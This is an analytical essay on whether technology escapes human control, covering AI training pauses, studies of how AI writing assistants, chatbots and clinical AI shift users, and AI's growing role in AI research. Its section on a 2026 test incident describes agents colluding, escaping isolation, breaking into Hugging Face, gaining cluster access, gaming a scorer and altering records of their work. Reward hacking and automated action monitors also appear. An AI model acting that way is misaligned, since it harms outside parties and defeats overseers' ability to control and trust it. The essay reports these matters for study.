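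OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published the same day, supports limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people, but also says that competition drives progress and helps prevent a concentration of power. The two positions would be consistent if every company faced the same limits, but no law yet imposed them.

### Refusal by users and the public

Most people are not in a position to pause a training run, and many can't avoid the results of one. In *Down with AI doom*, Devlin (2026) describes a report on resistance to AI from the institute she leads at King's College London. Seventy per cent of the people surveyed in Britain thought they would find it difficult or impossible to avoid AI. One respondent pointed out that a person who stops using AI is still exposed to it. For example, an employee can refuse to use a chatbot, but her employer may still use one to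 sort job applications.

This finding measures how people feel about avoiding AI, not how many have tried. If Dotson is right, though, the feeling itself makes people less likely to demand a say. Discover Magazine's *Is AI Dominance Inevitable?*, by an ethicist at the University of Massachusetts Boston, argues that it is misleading to claim AI will prevail whatever people want, and that this claim is the latest version of an old determinist argument.

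Users also have little time to object to AI. *AI is already here* (Research Communities by Springer Nature, 2026) argues that societies rarely negotiate the terms of a technology before it is part of everyday life. It cites research on 130 technologies in 228 countries, which found that newer, smaller and simpler ones generally spread faster. A chatbot can arrive in a software update to a phone someone already owns, so the owner can't refuse it by not buying it.

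Devlin thinks the public has more power than it feels, and points to copyright lawsuits, letters to members of parliament and marches against data centres. Of these, opposition to data centres has the best record of stopping something, because a building needs land, water and a permit. Data Center Watch, which tracks such disputes in the United States, reported that by March 2025 local opposition had blocked $18 billion of projects and delayed another $46 billion. But a company can still build in another town that wants the tax revenue, so one community's refusal has little effect on AI unless many others refuse as well.

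### What the pauses show

The pauses of 2026 show that AI companies can stop, at least temporarily. No law required OpenAI to suspend training or Anthropic to delay it, and Lotz reports that both companies acknowledged the competitive disadvantage. Roger Dearnaley, commenting on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), says that Anthropic is also moving a significant number of researchers from improving capabilities to safety work. This could slow its progress for much longer than six weeks.

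But the companies also had selfish reasons to pause. OpenAI needed to stop its models from breaking out of its own systems, and a thief who stole Anthropic's parameters would have the company's most valuable product. These pauses therefore fit AI Impacts' definition only in part. Anthropic's investors didn't seem to mind the delay either. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, the company's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement. Tech Trenches' blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* notes that index funds had to buy the shares that day, so the rise may have had little to do with the delay. It adds that both the original date and the new one come only from Anthropic's own documents.

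The length of the pauses doesn't show that competition ruled out longer ones. OpenAI may have resumed because it had finished its repairs. Anthropic's delay is more informative because Amodei himself explained how it set the company back in the race. He called six weeks very substantial when American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models.

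Suppose that a company leads by 13 weeks, and that its nearest rival never pauses and otherwise works at the same speed. After n pauses of six weeks each, the company's lead in weeks is

13 − 6n.

A company that is 7 weeks ahead of its rivals after one pause is 1 week ahead after two and 5 weeks behind after three. It can therefore pause once or twice whether it is free to choose or is only using up a lead that it will soon have to protect. The events of 2026 fit both readings, although Anthropic's change of policy in February is some evidence for the second, less hopeful one.

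A better test would be a pause that outlasts the company's lead. Amodei has said that Anthropic will extend its delay if it is not satisfied with its progress on safety by January. Suppose Anthropic published its conditions in advance, outside evaluators found them unmet, and OpenAI then released a clearly better model and began to take Anthropic's customers. If Anthropic kept waiting for months, this would be strong evidence that a maker can refuse even when it loses business by doing so. If it resumed training with the conditions still unmet, competition would better explain its behavior. A law that made every company wait could be good policy, but it would not settle this question, because no company would have to fall behind to comply.

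## Do machine learning systems change the people who use them?

The companies that make a system can at least pause its training for a few weeks. Most users see only the finished product and may not notice how it affects them.

A determinist who accepts the society claim expects a system to have much the same effects wherever people use it. Defenders of social shaping expect the effects to vary with the institutions that build and deploy the system. Ihde's idea of multistability suggests a few stable patterns of use. For example, some people might come to rely on a writing assistant while others use it as a spelling checker. An instrumentalist can accept almost any change in behaviour as long as people's ends stay the same.

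Even a large effect on users is weak evidence that technology controls them if it fades within months or if they can undo it by changing software.

### Predictions that change what they predict

In *Performative Prediction* (2020), Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues gave a mathematical account of models that alter the data engineers later train them on. They call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it is about. For example, a bank that expects a borrower to default may charge her a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) lists recommender systems and traffic forecasts among its examples.

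Engineers usually assume that their data come from a fixed source. Perdomo and colleagues instead write D(θ) for the distribution of data that results when a model with parameters θ is in use. Engineers who retrain a model collect the data it has helped to produce and fit the next model to them:

θₜ₊₁ = arg min over θ of E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θₜ).

Here Z is one person's data, ℓ is the error on it, and E is the average. A model is performatively stable if retraining on the data it produces gives the same model.

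Suppose that the invented video platform predicts that a viewer will watch θ minutes of cookery each evening, and that it promotes cookery more when the prediction is higher. On average she watches

10 + 0.5θ

minutes. With squared error, the best prediction is the average outcome. If the engineers start with a prediction of 0, she watches 10 minutes, so retraining gives 10. She then watches 15 minutes, then 17.5, and each round halves the remaining distance to 20. At 20 the prediction is correct on average and retraining no longer changes it.

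The 0.5 is the strength of the feedback. If it were 1, the predictions would keep growing (10, 20, 30 and so on), though a real viewer's time is limited. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges if the feedback strength is below γ/β, where γ measures how sharply the error curves around its lowest point and β limits how fast its slope can change. For squared error this ratio is 1. At or above the threshold, retraining can fail to converge.

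Engineers who looked only at the latest data might conclude that this viewer likes to watch 20 minutes of cookery. To learn that she would have watched 10 minutes without promotion, they would have to switch the promotion off for some viewers and compare them with the rest.

A stable model also may not have the lowest error. In another of the paper's examples, people belong to two groups, X = 1 and X = −1, and the model predicts a probability of ½ + θX for some outcome. Suppose the true probability is ½ + 0.2X + 0.2θX. Retraining settles at θ = 0.25, where the model correctly predicts 75% for the first group. But the average squared error is lowest at θ = 1/3, where the model predicts 83% for that group and the true figure is about 77%. The exaggerated prediction makes people's behaviour more predictable, which reduces the error by more than the exaggeration adds. An engineer who minimised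 error with full knowledge of the feedback would therefore make people easier to predict, whether or not she intended to.

*Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) describes a case in which retraining settles on the model whose error is highest once the feedback is taken into account. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) warns that methods for reaching stability may also favour models whose data vary less, which can increase bias.

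The theory leaves out memory. Perdomo and colleagues assume that the same model always produces the same data, so if the platform returned its prediction to 0, the viewer would go straight back to 10 minutes. A real viewer might have come to love cookery by then, or be sick of it. The theory therefore describes how people respond to a system but not how it changes them. It also doesn't cover who chose to count minutes, or whether the viewer has an alternative to the platform.

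People respond to biased systems, even on simple tasks. In an experiment described in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, participants judged whether a set of 12 faces looked more sad or more happy, then saw a biased AI's answer. They changed their own answer about 33% of the time when the AI disagreed and 0.3% of the time when it agreed. The experimenters had told them that the AI was trained for the task, so they had some reason to defer to it, but the paper reports that their own judgements also became more biased.

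### Writing with an opinionated assistant

*Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023) asked 1,506 Americans to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. A third wrote alone. The others saw suggestions from GPT-3, an early language model, which the researchers had secretly instructed to argue either that social media is good or that it is bad.

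People with an assistant were about twice as likely as the control group to argue the assistant's side in any given sentence. Convenience explains part of this, since the effect was largest among those who wrote quickly. But participants' answers to a later survey question also shifted. In the control group, 35% said that social media is good for society, compared with 45% of those whose assistant favoured it. The shifts were small, at 0.22 and 0.19 standard deviations in the two directions. When the assistant supported a participant's own view, only 10% noticed that its suggestions were unbalanced.

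Sterling Williams-Ceci, Mor Naaman and their colleagues published a larger follow-up in *Science Advances* in March 2026. They ran two experiments with 2,582 people, whose stated attitudes again moved towards the AI's position, according to the abstract in beSpacific's *Biased AI writing assistants shift users’ attitudes on societal issues; Synthetic Sources?*. Particle.news' *Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds* puts the shift at roughly half a point on a five-point scale, even among people who did not accept the suggested text. An earlier version of the study, *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues*, reports that most participants were unaware of the bias.

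The follow-up covered subjects such as the death penalty and voting rights for felons. Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes* reports that the effect was consistent across topics and political leanings, and stronger than that of reading ready-made arguments. Warning people about the bias, before or after they wrote, did not prevent the effect.

*Reactive Writers* (2026) suggests why people don't notice when an AI assistant influences them. It draws on interviews with 19 writers and an analysis of 1,291 sessions with an assistant. Writers often began reading suggestions before they had worked out their own ideas, then elaborated on what the assistant offered. They felt in full control because they could always edit the text. They did control the wording, but they could feel this way even when the ideas had come from the assistant.

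Both experiments surveyed attitudes after the writing task, so they can't show that the change lasted. In Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, Naaman says that to flip an election "you only need 20,000 people in Pennsylvania". This is right about close elections, but the argument assumes that the shift lasts until polling day and that a widely used assistant leans the same way for nearly everyone.

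In the 2023 experiment, the same model moved people in opposite directions depending on a hidden instruction. So although the model's influence may be general, the researchers chose its direction.

### Essays that resemble one another

An assistant with no political bias could still make people's writing more alike. Jakesch and colleagues cite earlier work in which people who wrote with suggestions produced shorter, more predictable texts. In 2024 Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser published an experiment in which 293 people wrote very short stories, some with ideas from GPT-4. Readers rated the assisted stories as more creative on average, but those stories resembled one another more than the unassisted ones did.

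Whether writing with a language model makes people's essays more alike depends on the model. Vishakh Padmakumar and He He compared essays that people wrote alone, with GPT-3, or with a version of GPT-3 that its makers had adjusted using human feedback. Only the adjusted model made the essays significantly more alike. A company's training choices can therefore matter more than whether people write with a machine.

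The effect also depends on the writer. In 2025 Dhruv Agarwal, Naaman and Aditya Vashistha reported an experiment with 118 people in India and the United States, in which AI suggestions drew the Indian participants' writing towards American styles. The Indian participants had further to move because the model's style was already closer to American writing, though a determinist could point out that both groups used the same software and ended up writing more alike.

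These studies compared texts, and a person who submits a standard essay may still have unusual thoughts, but readers have only the text to go by. In *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026), 1,501 people wrote paragraphs about their political opinions and also edited AI-written ones until the text reflected their views. About 10,000 readers rated the paragraphs without knowing how they had been written, and the paper concludes that AI assistance distorted how they saw the writers. An assistant can thus change how other people see its user without changing the user.

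### Words from ChatGPT in human speech

Speech is better evidence than writing that a person has changed, because nobody can paste a chatbot's words into an unscripted conversation. In *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication* (2024), Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues studied podcasts, and they later extended their data to April 2026. They kept 824,634 episodes that seemed spontaneous and looked for words that ChatGPT used especially often, such as "delve".

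The estimate of how often people would have said "delve" without ChatGPT combines the frequencies of other words that had followed a similar path before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. In science and technology podcasts, the share of episodes containing "delve" rose to about 44% above this estimate 13 to 18 months after the release (95% confidence interval 22% to 63%). The rise was about 30% in education and business podcasts, though the education figure is less certain. Sports podcasts showed no rise.

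Use of "delve" then declined. By the end of the period it was 15% below the estimate in science and technology podcasts, and further below in business podcasts. The decline began around the time people learned to recognise the word as a sign of AI writing. OpenAI's later models also used it less. Other words that ChatGPT used often, such as "boast" and "meticulous", stayed more common than before.

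Yakura and colleagues also ran an experiment in which 496 people played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot. The chatbot used one of two synonyms for each thing, such as "mug" or "cup". After three minutes of unrelated puzzles, the participants described new pictures aloud with no chatbot present. They used the chatbot's word 58% of the time and the alternative 23% of the time. Only 15 participants had noticed a pattern in the chatbot's vocabulary.

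This is a large effect, but people pick up words from one another in the same way, and three minutes is a short test of whether a habit lasts. It also matters very little whether someone says "mug" or "cup". Yakura and colleagues worry that more important associations could spread by the same route, which is possible, but they did not test it. The history of "delve" suggests that people can reverse such a change once they notice it, though they are less likely to reverse a habit that nobody has made fun of.

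### Doctors who have used AI

It would be harder to recover a lost skill than a word one had stopped using. In August 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues published a study of four Polish centres where doctors had begun using AI to find adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. The software marks suspicious areas on the screen during a colonoscopy. After the centres introduced it, the doctors did some colonoscopies with it and others without.

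The researchers examined the procedures done without AI. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, reports that 19 experienced doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients in the three months before the AI arrived, and in 22.4% of 648 patients in the three months afterwards. The fall was 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

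If AI caused this, the effect is serious, because some of the missed growths would have become cancers. But the study only compared two periods, and the patients or the workload may have changed between them. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), the clinical AI researcher Venet Osmani says there are several reasons to be cautious about blaming AI alone. Budzyń and colleagues, quoted by HMP Global Learning Network, wrote only that continuous exposure to AI "might" reduce detection.

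A Norwegian trial found no such loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after their use of AI. Inexperienced doctors found polyps of at least 5 millimetres in 31.9% of patients before using AI, 39.5% while using it and 36.3% afterwards. After adjustment for differences between patients, only the improvement during AI use was statistically significant. Experienced doctors' rates were 28.3%, 26.7% and 27.2%, with no significant change.

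The Norwegian result doesn't rule out that AI harms skill. For experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp after AI were 0.93 times the odds before, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.76 to 1.12, so a moderate decline remains possible. The Polish estimate for adenomas was 0.69, with an interval from 0.53 to 0.89. The two intervals overlap, and the studies counted different growths.

The Polish and Norwegian studies may also have measured different things. The Polish doctors were switching between procedures with and without AI, while the Norwegians had stopped using it. A doctor who expects AI help with the next procedure may look less carefully during this one, even if she hasn't lost any skill. If so, a hospital could restore her performance by changing her routine, though nobody has yet tested this explanation.

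Training may matter too. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) states in its full title that this improves the quality of trainees' later colonoscopies, but the study followed only six doctors. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on another study, calls that study's findings a reassuring signal. Overall, the evidence fits social shaping better than a uniform loss of skill, but the studies are too small and too different to show which arrangements protect doctors' skills.

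### Persuasion by conversation

The largest experiments test systems that openly try to persuade people. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) studied 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three of their four experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it with an AI or a person, and rated it again. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

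The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who had chosen the issues and prepared for about eight hours. They moved opinions 8.3 points more than the control conversation did, and AI moved opinions 4.6 points more than they did. Forty-three of the debaters returned after training against the AI, and it still moved opinions 4.1 points more than they did.

The AI's advantage seems to come mainly from speed. It replied almost at once with about 294 words, while a debater took a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers made the AI write short, slow messages, it did no better than the trained debaters. Across groups of persuaders, the number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted persuasion very well, and better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants were also bad at telling which partners had given them false information.

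In the fourth experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control conversation, professional fundraisers raised the average gift by about 7 pence and AI by about 21 pence.

Most of these effects faded. The researchers contacted the participants again in September 2026. Among those who answered about policies, 5 to 10 months after their conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. When the donors received another £1 after about four and a half months, neither the AI nor the fundraisers had a detectable effect on their gifts. A single conversation therefore has little lasting effect, although talking to a chatbot every day might renew the effect before it fades.

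AI outperformed people on all ten policies, by between 3.0 and 9.6 points, and in 45 of 49 subgroups of participants. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) describes other experiments in which AI persuaded voters in the United States, Canada and Poland, again mainly with facts and evidence. Of all these results, this comes closest to what a determinist would predict. However, the researchers paid people to sit through a conversation and told the AI what to argue. Outside an experiment, companies and campaigns decide whether such conversations happen and which side the AI takes.

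### How the predictions did

Many groups of people seem to be susceptible in similar ways, as a determinist would expect, but how they change and how long the change lasts depend a good deal on other people's decisions. Researchers chose the writing assistant's opinion, OpenAI altered its models' vocabulary, and hospitals decide when doctors work without help. So far this evidence favours social shaping. But most of the experiments recruited paid volunteers online in Britain or America, so they hardly test whether different institutions produce different effects.

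These experiments are an even worse test of Ihde's prediction, because an experimenter normally gives everyone the same task. There is a hint of different patterns in the 2023 writing experiment, where about a quarter of the people with an assistant accepted none of its suggestions and a tenth let it write more than three-quarters of their post. One session can't show whether these were stable habits. A better study would give the same assistant to schools, newspapers and government offices in several countries, follow the users for years, and take it away from some of them, chosen at random.

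The instrumentalist's claim about ends is also hard to judge. Someone who changes her mind about a policy after hearing new facts may have the same ends as before and a better idea of how to achieve them. But false claims persuaded participants about as easily as true ones did, and someone misled by a false claim is not using the AI for her own ends in any ordinary sense.

### Influence and domination

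These experiments all measure influence, which is common and often welcome. A good teacher changes her pupils more than any chatbot has yet changed a study participant. Influence becomes domination, in Maas's sense of unchecked power, only if someone could direct it and the people affected could not stop them.

In 2022 the computer scientists Moritz Hardt, Meena Jagadeesan and Celestine Mendler-Dünner proposed a way to measure the first part. They defined a firm's performative power as the largest average change it could cause in people's data by changing its system. If the video platform can set its cookery prediction anywhere from 0 to 20, and the prediction is now 20, the platform can reduce the viewer's average from 20 minutes to 10. Its performative power over her is therefore 10 minutes. A high figure alone would not establish domination, because she might be able to escape that power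 by moving to a rival platform, or a regulator might forbid the firm to use it.

Hackenburg and colleagues point out that the companies supplying persuasive AI could gain influence even if everybody had equal access to it, since they decide which positions their models promote. To show that this amounts to domination, researchers would need to know who inside a company can change those positions, whether users or outside auditors could detect the change, how hard it would be for users to leave, and whether a court or regulator could reverse it. The failure of warnings in the writing experiments suggests that telling users about a bias does not give them much control over it.

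An experiment could miss domination because power can be unchecked without being used. If a writing assistant used by most of a country's civil servants had never favoured one side of a political question, researchers would find no effect on opinions, even if the company could change the assistant's hidden instruction overnight.

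## Can a learning system escape its makers' control?

A company that can change its assistant's hidden instruction overnight has control over the assistant. In 1960, two computing pioneers disagreed in *Science* about whether makers would always have such control over a machine that learns.

### Wiener and Samuel

In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, the American mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960) rejected the popular idea that nothing can come out of a machine unless somebody put it in. He thought this idea had led people to dismiss Samuel Butler's prediction too easily. His main example was a draughts-playing program. Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM who had written the best-known program of this kind, replied to Wiener that September.

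A program like this judges a position by adding up its features,

V = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + wₙfₙ,

where each f measures something such as an advantage in pieces or in available moves, and each weight w is how much that feature counts. Suppose that a piece counts for 3 and an available move for 1. A capture that gains one piece but costs four moves scores −1, so the program avoids it. A learning program also goes back over earlier games and looks for weights that fit the wins better. If it raises the value of a piece to 5, the same capture scores +1 and the program makes it, although nobody told it to. Wiener reported that after 10 to 20 hours of play and training, such programs could beat the people who had written them. He concluded that they escaped their makers' "completely effective control".

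This is a mild kind of escape, since the loser could still unplug the computer. Wiener worried more that people might not know when to unplug it. He compared them to a patient with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles work but who falls over because he can't sense his body's position. The owner of an automated bottle factory could go bankrupt, with a warehouse full of unsold bottles, before he learned that he should have stopped production six months earlier.

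Wiener also worried that people would give machines the wrong purpose. He illustrated this with W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw", in which a father wishes for £200 and receives it as compensation for his son's death. Wiener warned that if people cannot interfere with a machine once it has started, they had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire". His worst case was a machine that learned from war games and then won a real war on points while its own country perished. The two worries are worse together, because people can correct a bad purpose if they notice it in time.

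Samuel disagreed, and part of his reply is quoted in Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Arthur L. Samuel*. He wrote that a machine is not a genie and "does not possess a will". He argued that its apparent intentions are the programmer's, or "subsidiary intentions" that it derives from them by following the programmer's rules. Anyone who thinks otherwise, he wrote, must believe either in magic or that human will is an illusion. Commenting later on Wiener's work in *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, Samuel (1981) praised an earlier paper as level-headed and contrasted it with the 1960 article.

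Samuel was right that his program had no goals except the ones he gave it, but programmers do not always know what their programs will produce. Someone who writes a program to calculate the millionth digit of π has, in Samuel's sense, put that digit into the machine, and still has to run the program to find out what it is. Neither of Wiener's worries requires the machine to have a will, because a machine can get out of control without one, as a lorry does when its brakes fail.

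### What later systems showed

In 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol. In the second game it played a move that expert commentators first took for a mistake. The program estimated the chance of a human playing that move at about 1 in 10,000. Wiener was therefore right that learning machines can be original. But AlphaGo had no aim beyond winning at Go, which is consistent with Samuel's account.

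The same year, OpenAI trained a program to play a boat-racing game by rewarding it for points. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the program learned to collect the same targets over and over instead of finishing the race. This is a harmless version of "The Monkey's Paw". AI researchers use the term "reward hacking" for getting a high score in a way the makers did not intend.

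Fast software has caused trouble even when it did not learn. On 1 August 2012, faulty trading software at the American firm Knight Capital lost more than $400 million in about 45 minutes. The staff knew that something was wrong but not what it was, and one of their attempted repairs made the losses worse. Like Wiener's patient, they could act but lacked the information to act well.

Samuel's phrase "subsidiary intentions" fits draughts programs better than it fits modern language models. The makers write the rules for how training changes a model's parameters, but no rule specifies which intermediate steps the finished model may take towards a goal. A model can therefore derive from its makers' instructions a step that they have also forbidden.

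### The Hugging Face incident

This happened on a large scale in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could break into software. It used the results to decide what safeguards the models needed before release. The models worked as agents, using software tools to carry out long tasks without a person directing each step. Each agent was supposed to be isolated from the internet and, in these tests, from the other agents.

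OpenAI had left out the safeguards that normally stop its models from attempting dangerous hacking, because it wanted to see the most they could do. It also wasn't running its usual monitoring of the models' written reasoning on these tests. Before the incident, 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of its models, and some turned out to be impossible.

The agents found ways to exchange messages and reach the internet. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), a report by two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. They assigned one another jobs and looked for ways to fool the automatic scorer. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and obtained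 some private data. The agents also entered other outside accounts, and by 19 July they had administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters.

OpenAI (2026) first said on 21 July that the models had gone after the test's solutions. But after reading the agents' messages and reasoning, Wijk and colleagues concluded that the main aim seemed to be to learn how the scorer worked. Many agents already had the right answers by cheating, but they had read a paper about the test and expected the scorer to check how they had got them. The agents therefore attacked another company to get round a check that OpenAI's version didn't make.

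Samuel would object to any talk of what the agents "expected". Here the word is shorthand for what they wrote in their reasoning and how they then behaved, and it doesn't imply that they had a will. In their reasoning, some agents recognised that they were looking at an attack, and they declined to take part. Another noted that it should not harm a real company's systems, but continued after a second agent told it to go ahead. Many tried to alter the records of their own work, but Greenblatt (2026), in a summary of the *Brief independent investigation*, says that they mostly seemed motivated to deceive the scorer and only rarely to deceive people.

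### How people regained control

Hugging Face's security team detected the intrusion and stopped it with help from the company's own AI agents. OpenAI connected its tests to the attack only after an alert on 19 July about unusual activity on its own network. It began stopping the tests, then deactivated the research model responsible for most of the activity, encrypted it and restricted access to it. Many of the agents' runs had already ended on 12 July, for reasons that Wijk and colleagues could not establish.

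OpenAI could have acted much sooner. In late May, one of its teams saw agents leaving messages and using the internet. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), a security tool raised an alert on 27 June, but the staff on call decided they did not need to stop the test. In early July the agents' activity caused an outage, and engineers rebuilt the affected service, which happened to erase the messages. The people in charge of the repair did not know what the messages meant, so the tests resumed. By 8 July the agents were exchanging messages again.

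This supports Wiener's comparison with ataxia better than his argument about speed. Individual agents worked fast, but about six weeks passed between the first sightings and the attack, and OpenAI could have stopped the tests at any time. The people who had seen the warning signs had not conveyed their significance to the people who could act on them. That failure is common in large organisations, and it would have been dangerous even with a much slower machine.

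An instrumentalist can fairly say that OpenAI told its models to break into software, removed their safeguards and then failed to watch them. OpenAI estimates that its present monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the attack. In a later test, the instructions and software that ordinarily surround ChatGPT reduced the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure more than 100-fold. These are OpenAI's estimates about its own failure, made with hindsight, but they suggest that the makers' choices mattered a great deal.

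Even so, nobody at OpenAI chose the attack. If a dog owner leaves a gate open and the dog bites someone, she is responsible, but she did not control the dog. The agents escaped control for days, in the sense that they pursued an aim their makers had not set and would have forbidden.

The agents did not escape in the stronger sense that their makers couldn't stop them. That would require something like a copy running on computers OpenAI couldn't reach, and OpenAI reports nothing of the kind. Perhaps the most worrying detail is the agents' access to OpenAI's own cluster, because a company needs control of its computers to switch anything off.

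The outside investigation has limits too. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI, relied heavily on AI agents to read the records, and did not examine the security response. OpenAI could redact the report, though the investigators say it removed nothing important to their conclusions except what the text notes.

### One machine and technique as a whole

The Hugging Face incident does not necessarily prove that Ellul was right. *Man and Machine in the 1960s* (Hong, 2004) shows that writers of the period often discussed runaway machines and runaway technological societies together. The American critic Lewis Mumford, for example, described a "megamachine" of technology and bureaucracy that could escape even its managers' control. He also admired the astronaut John Glenn, who took over the controls of his spacecraft when its automatic system began to fail in 1962.

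Glenn's story shows why the two ideas should be kept separate. He regained control of the spacecraft, but this gave him no control over the rivalry that had led America and the Soviet Union to build spacecraft. If Ellul is right about that rivalry, it would have been just as autonomous if every machine in both countries had worked exactly as its operators intended. Ellul's claim is about why people keep choosing efficient methods, and a machine that its operators can fully control is often the most efficient one.

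Conversely, a society that is fully in charge of its technology in general can still produce a particular program that escapes its author's control. In 1988 Robert Morris, a student at Cornell, released a program that copied itself from computer to computer far faster than he intended. It disrupted thousands of machines, and when a friend tried to send out instructions for stopping it, the overloaded network delayed the message. Morris had lost control of the program, but technicians removed it within days, and a court later convicted him.

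The Hugging Face incident is therefore evidence about artefacts. Supporting Ellul's larger claim would require evidence about companies and governments, showing that neither OpenAI nor its rivals could respond by giving up such systems.

### AI that helps to build AI

Self-augmentation, Ellul's name for the undirected growth of technique, should be easiest to see where AI improves AI. On 17 September 2026 Anthropic published an index of how much of its own AI research and development its model Claude performs. Campbell (2026) reported the result in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the share that Claude "leads" rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. To lead a task, Claude must complete most of it from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude did not work fully autonomously in any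 area that Anthropic measured.

Anthropic used Claude to produce these ratings. Vlădescu's *Inteligența artificială își face urmași. Cât contribuie AI la construcția noilor variante* (2026), a Romanian article that draws on *The Wall Street Journal*, describes three Claude agents. The first searched internal messages and documents for about 15,000 activities, the second looked into how people and AI had done each one, and the third rated Claude's contribution. If the ratings tend to overstate that contribution, 26% is too high. A constant bias would distort the rise since February less, but better records of Claude's work could make its share appear to grow. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, Anthropic acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate AI's work and the lack of a standard method.

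A large share of the work also need not mean much faster progress. In its August risk report, as Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) describes it, Anthropic said that AI had made its research significantly faster but that it did not yet believe the pace had doubled. A formula that the computer designer Gene Amdahl inspired in the 1960s shows how this is possible. If AI makes a fraction p of the work k times faster and leaves the rest alone, the whole job goes faster by a factor of

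1 / ((1 − p) + p/k).

If writing code takes 40% of a research project and AI makes that part 45 times faster, the whole project goes only about 1.6 times faster, because the other 60% takes as long as before. Even if AI did 26% of a project instantly, the project would go only about 1.35 times faster. Anthropic's real gain could be larger, because Claude also helps with tasks it does not lead.

Later figures are higher. Rai, in *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*, cites the company's November stock market filing, which reports that Claude wrote more than 90% of code contributions in September. Over the preceding three months, the average daily volume of code per engineer was more than 45 times the 2024 level. More code isn't necessarily better, so METR's October estimate of a roughly 1.9-fold speed-up in benchmark progress is more relevant. Its confidence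 interval includes a doubling.

METR doubts that employees can estimate such effects accurately, as it explains in *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which covers an earlier Anthropic risk report. In a 2025 METR trial, 16 experienced programmers thought AI tools had made them about 20% faster, but they had taken 19% longer. Those tools were much weaker than today's, but people's impressions may be no more reliable now. METR also warns that research could accelerate substantially before AI automates all of it.

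### Whether the feedback sustains itself

Anthropic told investors that each version of Claude helps build the next, and that this continuously accelerates the company's progress. It had a financial reason to say this, because it was selling shares. Whether progress keeps accelerating in the long run depends on how quickly AI speeds up research compared with how quickly research gets harder.

Suppose that a new model takes 12 months to develop. If each model makes research 20% faster but the next improvement takes 30% more work, the next model takes

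12 × 1.3/1.2 = 13 months,

and the one after that takes about 14. AI is helping to build AI in this example, but progress still slows down. If each model makes research 50% faster instead, the next one takes 10.4 months and the one after that takes 9. Nobody knows the real numbers well. Research can certainly get harder. In 2020 the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues estimated that keeping up with Moore's law took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s. Ellul's argument that methods combine to produce more methods leaves out this rising cost.

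For now, people also limit the pace. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?*, citing an internal Anthropic study from October, reports that employees' agents spent around 80% of their session time waiting for human input. A Russian article on the same study, *Anthropic сократила джуниор-специалистов среди технических сотрудников с 27% до 9%* (2026), reports that in some teams, reading everything Claude produced in interactive sessions could take more than half the working week.

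This is evidence that people still direct the work, but it also gives the company a reason to involve them less. A manager who sees agents idle for most of the day will ask which approvals she could drop. Anthropic already relies on automatic checks for most of its supervision. Mint reports that in August about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. A monitor checked every action in advance and blocked about one decision in 47,000. A second system flagged roughly 100,000 records a week for further automated review, and people saw about 50 of them.

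An automatic check before each action is a sensible answer to Wiener's worry about speed, since no person could read a billion decisions a month. But the check works only if the monitor can detect actions people would object to, so part of Wiener's problem moves to another machine.

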